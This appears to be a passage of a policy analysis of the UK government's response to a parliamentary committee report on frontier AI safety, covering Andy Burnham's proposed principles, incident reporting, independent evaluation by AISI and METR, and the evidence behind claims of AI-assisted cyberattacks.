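| --- | --- | --- |
| People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Containment; power to halt deployment | Whether a government could order a company to stop |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Incident reporting | Whether this would be a legal duty, and the deadline |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Verification; access to models | Whether a developer could refuse |
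| AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Irreversible release | What to do about models anyone can download |

None of the four covers liability, protection for whistleblowers or risk thresholds. Without thresholds, the independent experts would have no agreed standard to check against. Burnham did suggest that these experts might work inside the labs. They could then learn much more about how the labs use their models internally than they would from a test shortly before release, provided that the company could not choose the experts or edit what they published.

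His announcement contained no AI bill. The only legislation in it was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with an amendment providing for a review of whether its rules should cover government services. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so testing would remain voluntary for now. AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. He would also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

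The committee's report is mainly about domestic measures, such as requiring incident reports from companies that sell models in the UK. The UK could require these reports while international negotiations continued. There is a sensible case for seeking international principles first, because the leading developers are mostly abroad and companies could comply more easily with one set of rules than with twenty. But the Manchester summit was a year away, a long time given how quickly models were improving in AISI's cyber tests, and any agreement would need the consent of the United States and China.

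Journalists doubted whether the government would keep to its plan. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, had described ministers as struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. After Burnham's statement, Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged from Burnham's first four months in office that his timetable could shift dramatically.

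Burnham relied on incidents as heavily as the committee had. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, which is more than six times the earlier monthly average. In 2023, by contrast, NCC Group told the Lords that it saw little or no direct evidence of AI in the attacks it investigated. But Burnham did not give the numbers, and a rise from one report a month to seven would mean much less than a rise from a hundred to seven hundred. Some of the increase may also have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after months of alarming news.

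The attack on the DWP was his most prominent example. The government said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it, but investigators had not finished their work. Speed alone is weak evidence, because criminals have used ordinary automated software for decades. Records of what the attackers asked a model to do would be far stronger evidence. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Barker also reported Narayan's advice that people open a second bank account in case an attack makes their main one unusable. Both better defences and a second account would be useful whether or not the DWP's attackers had used AI.

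Two days before the session, Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Byrne asked whether the labs would accept Burnham's principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted work by METR, an outside evaluator. Byrne described the work as evidence about using AI to keep AI safe, although METR's report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Burnham answered that his principles had come partly from his conversations with the labs. Anthropic had allowed METR in, as the principle of independent verification would require, but four days after the session it refused to give Byrne the full report, so it kept control of what Parliament could read.

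The government has not yet formally responded to the report. Its response is due on 18 January 2027 under the usual two-month convention. AISI's international standards are planned for publication before then. Ministers have already missed their deadline for replying to the human rights committee.
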